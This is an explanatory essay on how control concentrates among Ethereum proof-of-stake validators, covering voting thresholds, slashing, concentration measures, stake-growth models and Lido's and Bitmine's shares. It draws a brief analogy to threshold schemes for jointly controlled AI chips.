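# Validator concentration and cartels in proof-of-stake networks, as evidence about jointly controlled AI chips

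## How does a proof-of-stake network divide control?

Proof of stake lets computers that do not trust one another keep a single shared ledger. The ledger, called a blockchain, is a sequence of blocks, each holding a batch of transactions, and every participant can keep a copy. The participants have to agree on the order of transactions. If someone sends the same coins to two people, every copy must show the same payment as the first and leave out the other. The participants settle the order by voting, without a bank or registry, under rules that set how much each vote weighs and how many votes make a result final.

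An open network can't rely on one vote per participant, because anyone can invent participants. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden call this the sybil challenge in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024), and note that it generally forces such a network to measure participants' size by something scarce. Proof of stake uses the network's own currency. To vote, an owner locks tokens in a deposit, called the stake, and runs a validator, which is a participant with a signing key that proposes and votes on blocks. Votes are weighted by stake, so splitting one deposit among a hundred keys gives the owner no extra voting power. On Ethereum, the largest proof-of-stake network by market value, the minimum deposit is 32 ether (ETH). At the end of September 2026, validators had 43.8 million ETH at stake, nearly 36% of all ether, according to The Block's *Ethereum staking hits record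 as yields fall and Solana activity grows* (2026).

The older method, proof of work, ties votes to computing power. Bitcoin still uses it, and Ethereum did until September 2022. Miners race to solve a puzzle by brute force, and the winner adds the next block. Whoever has most of the computing power can add blocks faster than everyone else combined and so rewrite recent history. The network cannot confiscate an attacker's machines because they exist outside the ledger. Its participants can collectively punish the attacker only by changing the puzzle, which makes honest miners' specialised machines useless too. Budish and colleagues describe this as "scorched earth". In proof of stake, deposits are held on the ledger, so the rules can destroy one holder's deposit without affecting anyone else's.

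### What a validator signs

Ethereum divides time into slots of 12 seconds and epochs of 32 slots. In each slot, the protocol picks one validator at random to propose a block. In each epoch, every validator signs one attestation, a message containing three votes. The head vote is for the block that the validator takes to be the latest. The other two votes are for checkpoints, the blocks that open each epoch. The target is the checkpoint that the validator wants to confirm next, and the source is the last checkpoint that it has seen supported by a two-thirds majority. Votes are weighted by stake. In an example from *Casper FFG*, a chapter of Benjamin Edgington's online handbook to the protocol (eth2book.info), a validator with 24 ETH has 75% of the weight of one with 32.

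A block becomes final after two rounds of voting. Once validators with two thirds of the stake have voted for the same source and target checkpoints, the target is "justified". Once the next checkpoint is justified on top of it, the earlier one becomes final, and honest validators will never go back on it. The first vote is in effect a conditional promise to keep the checkpoint, which the second vote makes unconditional. The process takes 12.8 minutes when the network runs smoothly.

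The two-thirds figure comes from an old result about unreliable networks. Suppose that up to f of n validators may be faulty. Faulty validators may never vote, so the network must be able to decide with only n − f votes. But the missing validators may be honest but slow, in which case up to f of the votes received came from faulty validators, leaving as few as n − 2f honest ones. For the honest votes to outnumber the faulty ones, n − 2f must exceed f, so n must exceed 3f. The network therefore tolerates faults in fewer than one third of its validators.

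Ethereum also penalises validators for contradictory votes. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017), the paper behind the finality rules, defines two offences. A validator must not sign two different votes for the same target height, and must not sign a vote whose span from source to target encloses the span of another of its votes. The paper proves that two conflicting checkpoints cannot both become final unless validators with at least a third of the stake have broken one of these rules. Each checkpoint needs votes from two thirds of the stake, so the two groups of voters overlap in at least one third, and every validator in the overlap has signed contradictory votes that anyone can check.

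Slashing automatically destroys a validator's stake when a block includes proof of its misconduct. The offender loses a small sum at once and leaves the validator set over about 36 days. The main penalty falls on day 18 and depends on how much other stake is slashed around the same time. eth2book.info's *Slashing* gives it as min(B, 3SB/T), where B is the validator's balance, S is the total stake slashed in the 36 days around the offence, and T is all the stake. If validators with 1% of the stake offend together, each loses about 3% of its balance. At 10% each loses 30%, and at one third each loses everything. A validator that offends alone loses almost nothing, because its main penalty rounds down to zero.

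### What one third, one half and two thirds can do

The table gives each threshold at the September 2026 stake. Dollar values use the 10 November price of 2,069.95 dollars per ether, from EconoTimes' *Staked Ether (ETH) Reaches 36.32% of Supply in Latest Ethereum Reading* (2026). The list of powers follows the Ethereum project's documentation, *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*.

| Coalition's share | ETH (million) | Value (US$ billion) | What it can do | What the rules take from it |
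|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1/3 | 14.6 | 30 | Stop finality; with fine control of message timing, make two conflicting histories final | A slow drain for silence; the whole stake for contradictory votes |
| More than 1/2 | 21.9 | 45 | Choose which branch the chain follows, shut out transactions, reorder recent blocks | Nothing, if it signs no contradictory votes |
| 2/3 or more | 29.2 | 60 | Make any valid block final without anyone else's vote | Nothing, unless it reverses blocks already final |

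A large enough coalition of validators can control which transactions enter the chain and in what order, but even the largest cannot create ether or spend other people's, because every node checks each transaction for a valid signature and a sufficient balance.

The coalition can stop finality simply by taking its validators offline together. After four epochs without finality, an emergency rule called the inactivity leak starts to drain the absent validators' deposits until those still voting hold two thirds of the stake again. The documentation calls a long absence very expensive, which is true for a coalition with half the stake, because it must lose half its deposits before finality returns. A coalition with 34% loses a much smaller share, because the other 66% make up two thirds once it has lost one percentage point of the total stake. That loss is about 440,000 ETH, or some 900 million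 dollars, roughly 3% of what the coalition holds.

Finalizing two conflicting branches costs the coalition far more. With 34% of the stake, it votes on both branches and steers half of the honest validators, who hold another 33%, to each. Each branch then has 67%, just over the two-thirds needed for finality. All of the coalition's validators have signed contradictory votes, so the penalty formula takes their entire stake.

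The deterrent is different when a coalition holds a majority. The coalition can leave out certain transactions and ignore blocks that include them without signing anything contradictory. Honest validators' software picks the heaviest branch, so they follow the censored chain and it continues to become final. The remedy lies outside the protocol. Users, exchanges and honest validators agree to abandon the coalition's branch for a minority one, leaving the coalition with tokens nobody wants. According to the documentation, this would be a substantial governance challenge, and some innocent people would lose out.

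The threat of slashing depends on the attacker's share of the stake and on network conditions. Budish and colleagues proved that a protocol can punish an attacker and spare everyone else if the attacker has less than two thirds of the stake, the honest holders stay online and messages arrive within a known time. Without that time limit, the guarantee fails once the attacker has a third of the stake. The attacker can show different histories to two groups that cannot communicate with each other, then sell its stake before they reconnect. *Bitcoin Staking* (2024) adds that validators with more than a third can keep the evidence against them out of the chain. Buterin and Griffith had foreseen a similar problem and again proposed the minority branch as the remedy. Slashing therefore works best against a coalition that the rest of the network can still outvote or abandon.

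An outsider would have to buy more ETH than the dollar values above imply, because its deposits would enlarge the total stake. It would need 21.9 million ETH to hold a third of the enlarged stake and 43.8 million to hold half. Two thirds would take 87.6 million, more than the roughly 78 million ETH that was not staked in September. New deposits also have to wait in a queue. HeadTopics' *Ethereum Staking Metrics Signal Bullish Shift as Entry Queue Surpasses Exit Queue* reported 1.23 million ETH waiting about 22 days, a pace at which 21.9 million would take more than a year. These obstacles protect Ethereum against a newcomer but do little to prevent an agreement among existing validators, who already have their stake. Where those validators run stake for customers, the tokens that slashing would destroy belong largely to someone else.

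### Thresholds in general, and who can block

Ethereum's voting rule is a weighted version of a threshold scheme, in which any k of n key holders can act together and fewer than k cannot. Every such scheme also has a blocking number, the smallest number of holders who can prevent action by refusing. It is n − k + 1, because fewer than k holders then remain. In a 5-of-9 scheme, five holders can act and five can block. In a 7-of-9 scheme, it takes seven holders to act but only three to block, and in a 9-of-9 scheme any single holder has a veto.

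The number of keys needed to act, k, and the number needed to block, n − k + 1, always add up to n + 1, so raising the first by one lowers the second by one. In a plain threshold scheme, a lost key has the same effect as a refusal. If n − k + 1 keys are missing, the system freezes until somebody changes the rules, which may itself take k keys. Ethereum differs because its inactivity leak reduces the weight of absent holders until the rest can proceed.

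### Counting keys and counting deciders

This arithmetic assumes that a different party controls each key. Two measures show the effect of one party controlling several keys. Both use the parties' shares of control, written in descending order as p₁, p₂ and so on.

The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of controlling entities that together reach a stated threshold t:

N(t) = the smallest m for which p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ reaches t

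The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use for market concentration, is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

It runs from near 0, for a great many tiny holders, to 1 for a monopoly.

A hypothetical network with 1,000 keys of equal weight looks very dispersed, with an HHI of 0.001 across keys. Now suppose that eight entities run 260, 200, 150, 120, 100, 80, 60 and 30 of those keys.

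| Power | Keys needed | Entities needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop finality (more than 1/3) | 334 | 2 |
| Steer the chain (more than 1/2) | 501 | 3 |
| Finalise alone (2/3 or more) | 667 | 4 |

The HHI across entities is 0.165, about the same as for six equal holders. If the first and third entities turn out to have the same owner, that owner has 410 keys and can stop finality alone, even though no keys have been transferred.

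The measures can also give conflicting results. If one entity that runs 340 keys and 66 that run ten each replace the eight entities, the HHI falls to 0.122, which looks like an improvement, yet a single entity can now block. A careful account needs both measures, because the HHI does not show who can reach a threshold and the Nakamoto coefficient leaves out everyone outside the smallest winning group.

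The coefficient also needs a stated threshold. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (Ju, Valavi and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 51%, which suits networks where a bare majority gains control, but a smaller share is enough to stop finality on Ethereum. *A Detailed Comparative Analysis of Blockchain Consensus Mechanisms* (Andrews, Ngo and Amiruzzaman, 2025) reports a value of 2 to 3 for Ethereum without stating a threshold, so a reader cannot tell whether two or three parties could halt the chain or rewrite it.

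The choice of measure can even reverse the apparent trend. Ju and colleagues found Ethereum's block production growing more dispersed, using Shannon entropy, which rises with both the number of entities and the evenness of their shares. *Consensus Power Inequality* (Tylinski, Satybaldy and Tasca, 2025) found the network more concentrated after it left proof of work. Ethereum's score fell from 0.3 to 0.15 on an inverted Gini scale, where 1 means perfect equality. But the Gini coefficient measures only inequality, so adding fifty small stakers to a network with a few very large ones makes it score as less equal, even though it now has fifty more deciders. This may have affected the second study, which compared 44 mining entities with 100 staking ones. Neither result shows how many parties could block.

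Raw validator counts are an even worse measure of control. Owners can put more than the minimum deposit behind one key, so the count can drop by a sixth without any change in who controls the network. The Defiant's *Ethereum Staking Breaks New Highs as Price Slumps* counted nearly 967,000 validators in February 2026, with 36.9 million ETH staked. By late October, HeadTopics reported about 815,000 validators with 44.2 million ETH, which raised the average deposit from 38 to 54 ETH.

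### The layers at which control can sit

It is hard to say who "has" a key, because several parties can each determine what it does. The token owner can withdraw the stake or move it elsewhere, but often signs nothing. One owner, the ether-holding company Bitmine, had 5.07 million ETH staked in late September 2026, between 11% and 12% of the total. Many owners use a staking pool, which combines their tokens and has validators run on their behalf. The largest pool, Lido, accounted for about 24% of staked ether early in 2026, according to The Block's *Ethereum staking hits all-time high with almost 30% of ETH supply locked*. Whether to count a pool as one decider or many depends on its contracts. A pool may only gather deposits for many independent operators, as the Ethereum documentation points out in *Proof-of-stake vs proof-of-work*. But if the pool can instruct those operators, or replace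 them when they disobey, they have little independence.

The operator runs the machines and usually has the signing keys, so it can directly cast votes, withhold them or cast contradictory ones. Software is the next level of control. Separate teams have written five versions of each of Ethereum's two main programs, because a bug in a version that most validators ran could finalize an incorrect chain without anyone intending it. At the lowest levels, a data centre can switch machines off, and a government can order everyone within its reach to stop or to exclude certain transactions. Neither can easily forge votes without the keys, so control at these levels is mostly the power to block, which has the lower threshold.

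Each layer has its own list of parties and its own Nakamoto coefficient. A network with forty operators, three hosting companies and one government is hard to control by bribing operators, but it is exposed to a court order. Ju and colleagues attribute to earlier work the view that a blockchain is only as decentralised as its least decentralised part. They object that failures in different parts have different effects. That objection is fair, but the older view seems the safer guide for anything that can stop validators from voting.

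### Concentration, capacity and collusion

Power is concentrated when few parties hold it. Showing this requires a list of keys, a defensible assignment of those keys to controlling entities at a named layer, and a threshold. The assignment is the least reliable of the three. Tylinski and colleagues relied on public labels, which covered 84.5% of Ethereum's stake on average. The unlabelled remainder could belong to thousands of people or to firms that already appear among the labels.

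To collude, parties need more than a large enough combined share of the stake. They must be able to communicate and to notice when one of them defects, and each must expect to gain more than it risks. Contracts, common ownership, the possible profit and the likely penalty all affect whether they meet these conditions. Five firms with the same investor might collude more easily than two bitter rivals under different regulators, even if each group holds 40% of the stake.

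Parties collude when they agree to use joint power that they would lack alone. A group that does so is a cartel. Proving collusion requires messages, payments, a common instruction, or behaviour that would harm each party so much if it acted separately that only an agreement explains it. Matching votes are not enough, because validators that run the same software or obey the same law will act alike without communicating.

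The ledger helps with only part of this. A contradictory vote is signed, so it proves misconduct by that key, but it is weak evidence of intent. Edgington reports that nearly every slashing on Ethereum came from an operator who ran the same keys on two machines by mistake; the one exception he names was an attack on a relay, an intermediary that passes blocks to validators. Contradictory voting is the offence that the ledger records best, but it is also the one that a cartel has most reason to avoid. The ledger is weakest as evidence of censorship, which a majority could commit without penalty, because a missing transaction may have been boycotted or may have offered too small a fee.

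Some proposals for joint control of AI chips also use a threshold, under which a chip would accept new operating rules only after k of n approvers, each a state or a bloc, had signed them. The safety of this arrangement would depend on each key being controlled independently. Proof-of-stake networks have relied on the same assumption with tens of billions of dollars at stake, and much of what followed is public, including who gathered keys, how fast, and what they did on reaching a threshold. The comparison is limited because a handful of named governments would not buy their votes on a market and might not post a deposit that could be destroyed. But a scheme with nine keys can tolerate far less hidden common control than one with 800,000, and a mistake about who controls two of the nine could determine who is able to act.

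## Why would stake gather in few hands?

Staking rewards alone should leave each holder's expected share of the stake unchanged, despite the common complaint that proof of stake makes the rich richer. The protocol pays validators new tokens in proportion to what they have staked, and they can stake those tokens to earn more. A holder with 30% of the stake earns thirty times as much as a holder with 1%, but both stakes grow at the same average rate. The stronger reasons for concentration are that validators cost money to run and that many owners would rather leave the work to someone else.

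### Proportional rewards and expected shares

Roşu and Saleh (2020), in *Evolution of Shares in a Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrency*, model a network that picks one holder at random for each block and pays that holder a reward of R tokens. The chance of being picked equals the holder's share, π, of the N tokens in existence. With probability π the holder ends up with πN + R tokens out of N + R, and otherwise it still has πN. Its expected share after the block is

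π × (πN + R)/(N + R) + (1 − π) × πN/(N + R) = π

A large holder wins the block reward more often, but its share also falls further whenever someone else wins. Suppose ten holders have one token each and the reward is one token. Each holder has a 10% chance of going from 1/10 to 2/11 and a 90% chance of falling to 1/11, so its expected share is still 1/10. The same is true at every later block, so a holder's expected share in ten years is its share today.

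According to Roşu and Saleh, buying more tokens doesn't help either if investors are indifferent to risk and everyone pays the same price, because the price already reflects a token's future rewards and dilution.

The result depends on everyone reinvesting. If a holder spends its rewards while all the others restake theirs at 2.63% a year, its share shrinks by 23% in ten years. *Equilibrium Staking Levels in a Proof-of-Stake Blockchain* describes rewards as a transfer from short-term holders to long-term ones. Ethereum's rules used to make reinvestment harder for small stakers, because a validator's stake counted only up to 32 ETH and staking more required a new validator with another 32 ETH. At today's yield, a single validator would take 38 years to earn that much, while an operator with 10,000 validators earns it every day and a half. The Pectra upgrade of 2025 removed most of this disadvantage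 by letting validators add rewards to their stake automatically.

*Stability of shares in the Proof of Stake Protocol* (2022) adds new arrivals to the model and finds that they dilute the founders' shares, but have less effect the more tokens the founders hold at launch. In *Blockchain Monetary Policy, Strategic Participation, and the Dynamics of Decentralization*, Ferraioli, Penna and colleagues (2025) cite an empirical study by Irresberger and Yang, which found that entry and exit drove concentration in working networks, rather than faster compounding by large holders.

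### Luck and the reward schedule

Even if a party's expected share stays constant, its actual share can move far from where it started, because an early winner is more likely to win again. Fanti, Kogan and colleagues (2018), in *Compounding of Wealth in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies*, illustrate this by imagining Bitcoin as a proof-of-stake network that began with 50 coins and paid 50 more for each block, so the first reward alone would have doubled the supply. Under the distribution they derive, a party that started with a third of the coins would still expect to have a third in the long run, but it would have about a 31% chance of ending with less than 5% and a 6% chance of ending with more than 95%.

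The two papers agree on a holder's average eventual share but differ on how worrying the spread around it is, which depends on the size of the rewards relative to the initial supply. Roşu and Saleh show that, with a constant reward, the variance of a holder's eventual share is π(1 − π)/(N + 1), where π is the holder's initial share and N is the initial supply divided by the reward. For a holder who starts with half the tokens, the standard deviation is 29 percentage points when N is 2 but only about 1 point when N is 2,000.

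On Ethereum, N is very large. If a single validator received each block's entire reward, then at a yield of 2.63% the current stake would equal about 100 million rewards, and the eventual share of a holder with 1% would have a standard deviation of 0.001 percentage points. In fact, most of the reward pays for attestations, which every validator makes, so luck matters even less. Luck could matter a great deal on a new network with few tokens and generous rewards.

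The reward schedule also affects how stake is distributed. Fanti and colleagues proved that, for a fixed total reward over a fixed number of blocks, shares of stake vary least under a geometric schedule, in which each reward is the same percentage of the existing stake. This keeps rewards small early on, when they could change the distribution most. With Bitcoin's starting values and 1,000 blocks, a geometric schedule reduces the variance by about nine tenths.

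This advantage disappears if the geometric schedule continues for long enough. Constant rewards shrink relative to the growing supply, so they change shares less and less, while geometric rewards keep changing them by the same amount. Roşu and Saleh simulated both schedules for a holder with half of an initial 100 tokens. The table gives the standard deviation of that holder's share in percentage points, calculated from Fanti and colleagues' formulas.

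| Blocks | Constant reward | Geometric reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 11.8 |
| 25,000 | 5.0 | 18.3 |

With geometric rewards and unlimited time, each holder ends up with either all of the stake or none of it. One holder could therefore take over such a network without any plan or misconduct, although it might take a very long time.

### Running costs

Neither model includes fixed operating costs. A computer, an internet connection and the time to look after them cost roughly the same whether they serve one validator or a hundred. Roşu and Saleh do consider a cost for each block produced and find that it does not change their result, but a large holder pays proportionately more of this cost because it produces more blocks.

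Validators earned 2.63% a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). One validator with 32 ETH therefore earns about 0.84 ETH a year, or 1,742 dollars at the November price of about 2,070 dollars. The table assumes that running this validator costs 1,000 dollars a year, and that an operator with 10,000 validators spends 1 million dollars a year on staff and equipment.

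| | One validator | 10,000 validators |
|---|---|---|
| Stake (ETH) | 32 | 320,000 |
| Yearly reward (ETH) | 0.84 | 8,416 |
| Yearly reward (US$) | 1,742 | 17.4 million |
| Assumed yearly cost (US$) | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Cost as share of reward | 57% | 6% |
| Yield after cost | 1.12% | 2.48% |

Most owners don't have 320,000 ETH, but they can share in the large operator's low costs through a pool. *Market Inefficiency in Cryptoasset Markets* (2026) reports that Lido takes 10% of rewards. An owner with 32 ETH would pay it 174 dollars a year and keep 1,568, but would keep only 742 by running a validator alone. On these assumptions, running one's own validators pays better only above about 184 ETH, or 380,000 dollars. But someone who already has a suitable computer and enjoys looking after it might count the cost as less than 174 dollars a year, and then staking alone is cheaper even with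 32 ETH.

The cost is in dollars and the reward in ether, so a fall in ether's price hurts small operators most. At 1,188 dollars per ether, the single validator's reward would only just cover its cost. More staking by other people has a similar effect because it lowers the yield. *Towards a Formal Framework of the Ethereum Staking Market* (Arnold, Beccuti and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula 166.4/√D for the yield from newly issued ether, where D is the total stake in ETH. If all 122 million ETH were staked, the yield would be about 1.5%, and the assumed cost would take nearly all of a single validator's reward.

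Irregular income is another reason to join a pool. A 32 ETH validator proposes about two blocks a year on average, and has roughly a one-in-seven chance of proposing none. Most blocks bring the proposer little beyond the standard reward, but a few bring a large sum in fees and maximal extractable value (MEV), the profit available to whoever chooses a block's transactions and their order. Arnold and colleagues note that a solo staker may wait several years for such a block, while a pool receives them regularly and shares them out. Joining a pool with 1% of the stake reduces the variance of a 32 ETH holder's share by a factor of almost 14,000, according to Fanti and colleagues' formula. This smoothing matters less than it used to. Fees and MEV made up only 0.10 percentage points of the 2.63% yield in the third quarter, so a solo staker who never won a valuable block would lose little.

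### Minimum deposits, brands and custody

Many owners have less than the 32 ETH minimum for staking alone, so they can stake only through a pool or another intermediary. The minimum is about 66,000 dollars at the November price, and *Your Loss is My Gain* (2026) put it at more than 100,000 when ether cost more. The minimum keeps the network manageable by limiting the number of validators that have to exchange messages.

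Owners then tend to choose an intermediary they already know. *ETH Issuance Discovery Research* describes retail customers as "sticky" because they choose by convenience and trust in a brand, and stay with platforms such as the exchange Coinbase even when the yield is lower. Institutions care more about security and legal compliance, and some would accept a yield of 1%. A new operator would struggle to win either group by charging a lower fee. At a yield of 2.63%, halving a 10% fee saves the customer 0.13 percentage points a year.

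Custody can concentrate stake even when nobody chooses a validator. An exchange or fund custodian already holds its customers' tokens and can stake them without the customers moving them. *Maximum Viable Security* points out that 8 of 11 American funds holding bitcoin used Coinbase as their custodian, and suggests that funds holding ether might do the same. One company could then run most of the validators for competing funds with millions of investors. Each fund could reasonably choose that company because it is good at guarding keys, without considering what the other funds had done.

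### Liquid staking tokens

Owners of staked ether must queue to withdraw it. A liquid staking token, such as Lido's stETH, is a claim on pooled stake that the owner can sell at once or use as security for a loan. A token with many buyers is easy to sell without moving the price, which makes lenders more willing to accept it, and both advantages attract more deposits. A rival provider may charge less and run its validators just as well, but its token is less useful until enough people hold it. *Endgame Staking Economics* describes the result as "winner-takes-most".

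The extra income from lending or trading the token can outweigh the pool's fee. Lido's 10% fee costs a staker about 0.26 percentage points a year, so a holder who earns 0.3% by lending stETH earns more than even a solo staker with no running costs. But the holder takes on the risk that the borrower or the lending program fails.

This network effect can keep increasing a token's advantage as more of the market adopts it, whereas an operator's cost advantage from economies of scale must eventually run out, because once costs are only 6% of rewards there is little left to save. *FAQ*, which argues on the Ethereum research forum for reducing rewards, warns that if nearly everyone staked, a single entity or cartel could come to control a large proportion of all ether. Users might then hesitate to abandon its branch of the chain after an attack, because their own money would be on it.

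However, one token can dominate without any single operator dominating. Arnold and colleagues model Lido as an intermediary that spreads deposits evenly among many competing operators and sets the fees they receive. The network effect then concentrates control over who runs the validators, but the keys stay spread among the operators.

### A model of investors and users

In *The Financialization of Proof-of-Stake*, Perepelitsa (2026) predicts that professional investors will eventually do all the staking on Ethereum. In the model, investors divide their wealth between staking and a risky outside market, while consumers need some unstaked ether to pay for transactions. Consumers hold γ/y in unstaked ether, where y is the staking yield and γ measures their need for ready money. When the yield falls, they give up less by leaving ether unstaked, so they stake less.

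Investors stake a fraction (y − μ + σ²)/σ² of their wealth, where y is the staking yield, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the outside market's return. In Perepelitsa's simulation, which uses a 5% mean return and 30% volatility, investors stake 44% of their wealth even when the yield is zero. They do this because they want something safe to balance the risky market. As outside returns increase their wealth, their stake grows and the yield falls towards zero. Eventually, consumers stop staking altogether.

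Several assumptions make this conclusion doubtful. The model measures all wealth in ether and ignores its price, so staking looks safe, but ether is a volatile asset to a fund that reports in dollars. The model also includes no source for the ether that investors stake. Their stake grows exponentially while new issuance becomes tiny in comparison, so they must be buying from someone, yet consumers in the model never sell. On Ethereum's actual issuance schedule, the yield would not fall even to 0.5% until about 1.1 billion ETH were staked, which is nine times the present supply. Perepelitsa also describes the proof of the main result as an informal sketch.

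Even if investors did take over, there might be many of them. A million investors could each run their own validators, or they could all use one custodian. The model describes which kind of owner holds the stake, and a few entities would control it only if scale, brand and custody also concentrated control.

### A model of rewards for performance

Ferraioli and colleagues study networks that favour capable validators, such as those with faster hardware. In one version, every validator takes part, and the chance of winning a block depends on a weighted mix of capability and stake. Each validator's expected chance of winning then stays at its starting level, as in Roşu and Saleh's model, so the mix cannot correct an unequal start. In one of their simulations, the most capable of four validators has 40% of the total capability but only 1 of 61 tokens. Even with a 90% weight on capability, it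 wins only about a quarter of the rewards on average.

In another version, players can sit out a round, and the token's value rises with the number of parties needed to control a majority of the participating stake, so large holders have a reason to sit out. In an example with three players who start with one token each, the most capable player wins the first two rounds and then has three of the five tokens. It sits out the third round because its presence would reduce the token's value. It returns in the fourth and wins again, which gives it four of seven tokens. Its absence would now leave another player with a majority of the participating stake, so sitting out no longer helps, and it wins every later round.

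Sharing rewards equally among participants prevents this, but brings back the sybil problem that weighting by stake avoids. Ferraioli and colleagues give the example of a holder with 9 of 17 tokens who splits them between two identities. The holder collects two reward shares, and a majority appears to require two parties when it still requires only one.

The model assumes that players look only one round ahead and that the total reward is constant. It leaves out running costs, delegation and pools, which are the main forces on Ethereum. Its most distinctive assumption, that dispersion raises a token's price, can be tested. If it holds, prices should fall when a large operator gains share for reasons unrelated to other news, and large holders should withdraw stake as they approach a threshold. The evidence so far is thin. Ferraioli and colleagues mention Bitcoin mining pools that reduced their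 own power before reaching 51%, and a 21% fall in the price of Hyperliquid's token after a rumour about the network's validators. However, the headline of the news report they cite for the Hyperliquid case links the fall to fears of a North Korean hack.

### A cut in rewards as a test

Several of these theories differ on what would happen if Ethereum reduced its rewards. Arnold and colleagues expect solo stakers to lose share, because users of pools and exchanges have other income. They simulated their model 5 million times under each of two reward schedules. However, their model lets each kind of owner use only one staking method, so it can show changes in how much owners stake but not solo stakers moving to a pool. An earlier model by Ma, which they discuss, predicts that each method's share would stay the same.

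Perepelitsa's model predicts a much larger shift. With the simulation's starting values, its equations give about 28 million ETH staked by consumers and 8.7 million by investors. Halving the issuance rate would reduce the consumers' stake to 6.5 million and the investors' to 8.0 million.

The recent fall in yields doesn't show how lower yields affect who stakes, because new stake was one of the reasons yields fell. Validators' yield dropped from 2.81% to 2.63% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while nearly 2 million more ETH flowed in. A rule change would separate cause from effect more clearly. Ethereum's developers are discussing one, *EIP-8363*, and a solo staker wrote in the discussion that it would probably push them to unstake. They might not follow through, so a better test would be to record solo stakers' share before and after such a change, along with the number of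 entities that receive any stake they give up.

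## How quickly did Ethereum's stake concentrate?

Ethereum opened staking on 1 December 2020. Lido launched on 18 December and became the largest staking pool. By May 2022, about 17 months later, it had 32.5% of all staked ether, according to a history of the pool by the research firm Four Pillars. That was within a percentage point of the one third that can stop finality. By June 2026 Lido's share had fallen to 20.7%, but other large holders had grown. If Lido counts as one entity, the number of parties needed to stop finality rose only from two to three.

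### Lido's rise

Lido's stake grew from about 76,000 ETH in January 2021 to 4.1 million in May 2022, and growth seems to have been fastest at the end. ForkLog's *Lido's Share in Ethereum Staking Drops to 25%* cites an analyst, Tom Wan, who called that July 2025 share the lowest since March 2022. If his series matches Four Pillars' figures, Lido's share rose by about seven percentage points in the two months before May 2022. The exchange Kraken was second with less than 10%, according to Shen (2022), *Lido, the largest Ether staking service, has a centralization problem*. Rocket Pool, the next-largest pool of Lido's kind, had 182,000 ETH, less than a twentieth of Lido's total.

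Some of Lido's stETH tokens went to Anchor, a lending program on the Terra blockchain that accepted a version of them as security for loans. When Terra collapsed in May 2022, holders moved about 616,000 of these tokens back to Ethereum, equal to 15% of Lido's stake. Many sold, and by mid-June stETH traded at about 93% of ether's price. Lido still kept its whole stake, because Ethereum did not allow anyone to withdraw staked ether until April 2023. Until then, Lido's share could fall only if new deposits went elsewhere.

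### Why the published peaks differ

Lido's share of staked ETH seems to have approached one third twice, in spring 2022 and again in late 2023. Four Pillars starts its comparison at 32.5% in May 2022, but also mentions a peak in 2023 and a share of 33%. An undated Digital Money Box post, *Coinbase Ranks As Second Largest ETH Staking Entity*, puts Lido at one third and Coinbase at 3.873 million ETH, or 14.1%, which implies a total of 27.5 million. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (Grandjean, Heimbach and Wattenhofer, 2023) counted 572,497 validators with about 18.3 million ETH in mid-May 2023, when the network admitted at most 1,800 new validators a day. At that pace the total would have reached 27.5 million in October, so the post probably dates from autumn 2023.

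Differences in method may explain the remaining gaps. *Measuring the Concentration of Control in Contemporary Ethereum* (2023) puts Lido at 30% in December 2023, only a few months after the post. One possible difference is whether the total includes validators waiting to join. In mid-May 2023, 48,903 validators were waiting. A pool with 33% of the active stake and nothing in the queue would have had 30.4% of the active and waiting stake combined.

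Estimates also depend on how validators are matched to their operators, particularly for exchanges. Dune, a data service behind several of these figures, infers who runs a validator from deposit addresses, withdrawal addresses and patterns in the contracts used. Coinbase disclosed that it ran validators with 3.84 million ETH on 4 March 2025, or 11.42% of the total, Cointelegraph reported. In July, ForkLog put its share at 6.9%, or about 2.4 million ETH. It seems more likely that the lower figure leaves out validators Coinbase ran for other companies than that Coinbase lost more than a third of its stake in under five months. An exchange that stakes for funds and custodians may use addresses that outsiders do not recognise as its own.

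### Lido's relative decline

Lido's stake roughly doubled between May 2022 and June 2026, from 4.1 million to 8.6 million ETH. The total staked on Ethereum more than tripled, from about 12.6 million to 41.5 million ETH, and Lido received only 16% of the net increase. Four Pillars therefore attributes Lido's falling share to faster growth elsewhere rather than to ether leaving the pool.

That is true of the four years as a whole but not of the last fifteen months, when Lido lost ETH. It had about 9.4 million ETH in March 2025, or 28% of the total, and about 800,000 less by June 2026. If it had kept all of it, its share would still have fallen to about 22%. Withdrawals therefore explain roughly a fifth of the decline in its share, and growth elsewhere explains the rest. In one month of summer 2025, Lido lost about 285,000 ETH while Figment, a company that runs validators for institutions, gained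 344,000, according to Australia News (2025).

The same article quotes Darren Langley of Rocket Pool, who credits a community effort to keep Lido below one third. Four Pillars gives more weight to institutions, which began staking on a large scale in 2025. They wanted separate accounts, legal compliance and clear reporting, so they ran their own validators or hired specialists. Both explanations come from interested parties, since Rocket Pool competes with Lido and Four Pillars runs a validator business.

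The dates don't fully support either account. Critics were already urging Lido to limit itself in May 2022, but its token holders voted against a limit, and its share was back near one third in late 2023. Its share then fell to 28% by March 2025, before most of the institutional money arrived. Public pressure may have contributed to that first fall, and so may competition from newer pools such as EtherFi, which earns extra income by also pledging staked ether to other services. After March 2025, institutions clearly had the larger effect.

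### Treasury companies and funds

Bitmine, an American company that buys ether for its own treasury, began staking on a large scale in December 2025. Coinspeaker's *Bitmine's $1B Ethereum Bet Ignites Supply Squeeze Fears* reported that the company had staked 408,627 ETH by 28 December, most of it within two days. That was about 1% of all staked ether. By mid-June 2026 Bitmine had 4.72 million ETH staked, according to Asianet Newsable's *BitMine Nears 5% Of All Ethereum As Tom Lee Keeps Buying*. It had added as much stake in under six months as Lido had in its first 17 months. Bitmine accounted for more than half of the 8.7 million ETH that holders other than Lido added between March 2025 and June 2026.

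Bitmine's growth has since slowed. It owned 6.09 million ETH on 22 November 2026 and had staked 5.23 million of it, according to The Block's *Bitmine adds 7,819 ETH as Tom Lee makes the 'hard money' case* (2026). Bitmine says it aims to own 5% of all ETH, and it has almost reached that. If it stopped there and staked everything, it would have about 13.5% of all staked ETH, assuming nobody else added or withdrew any.

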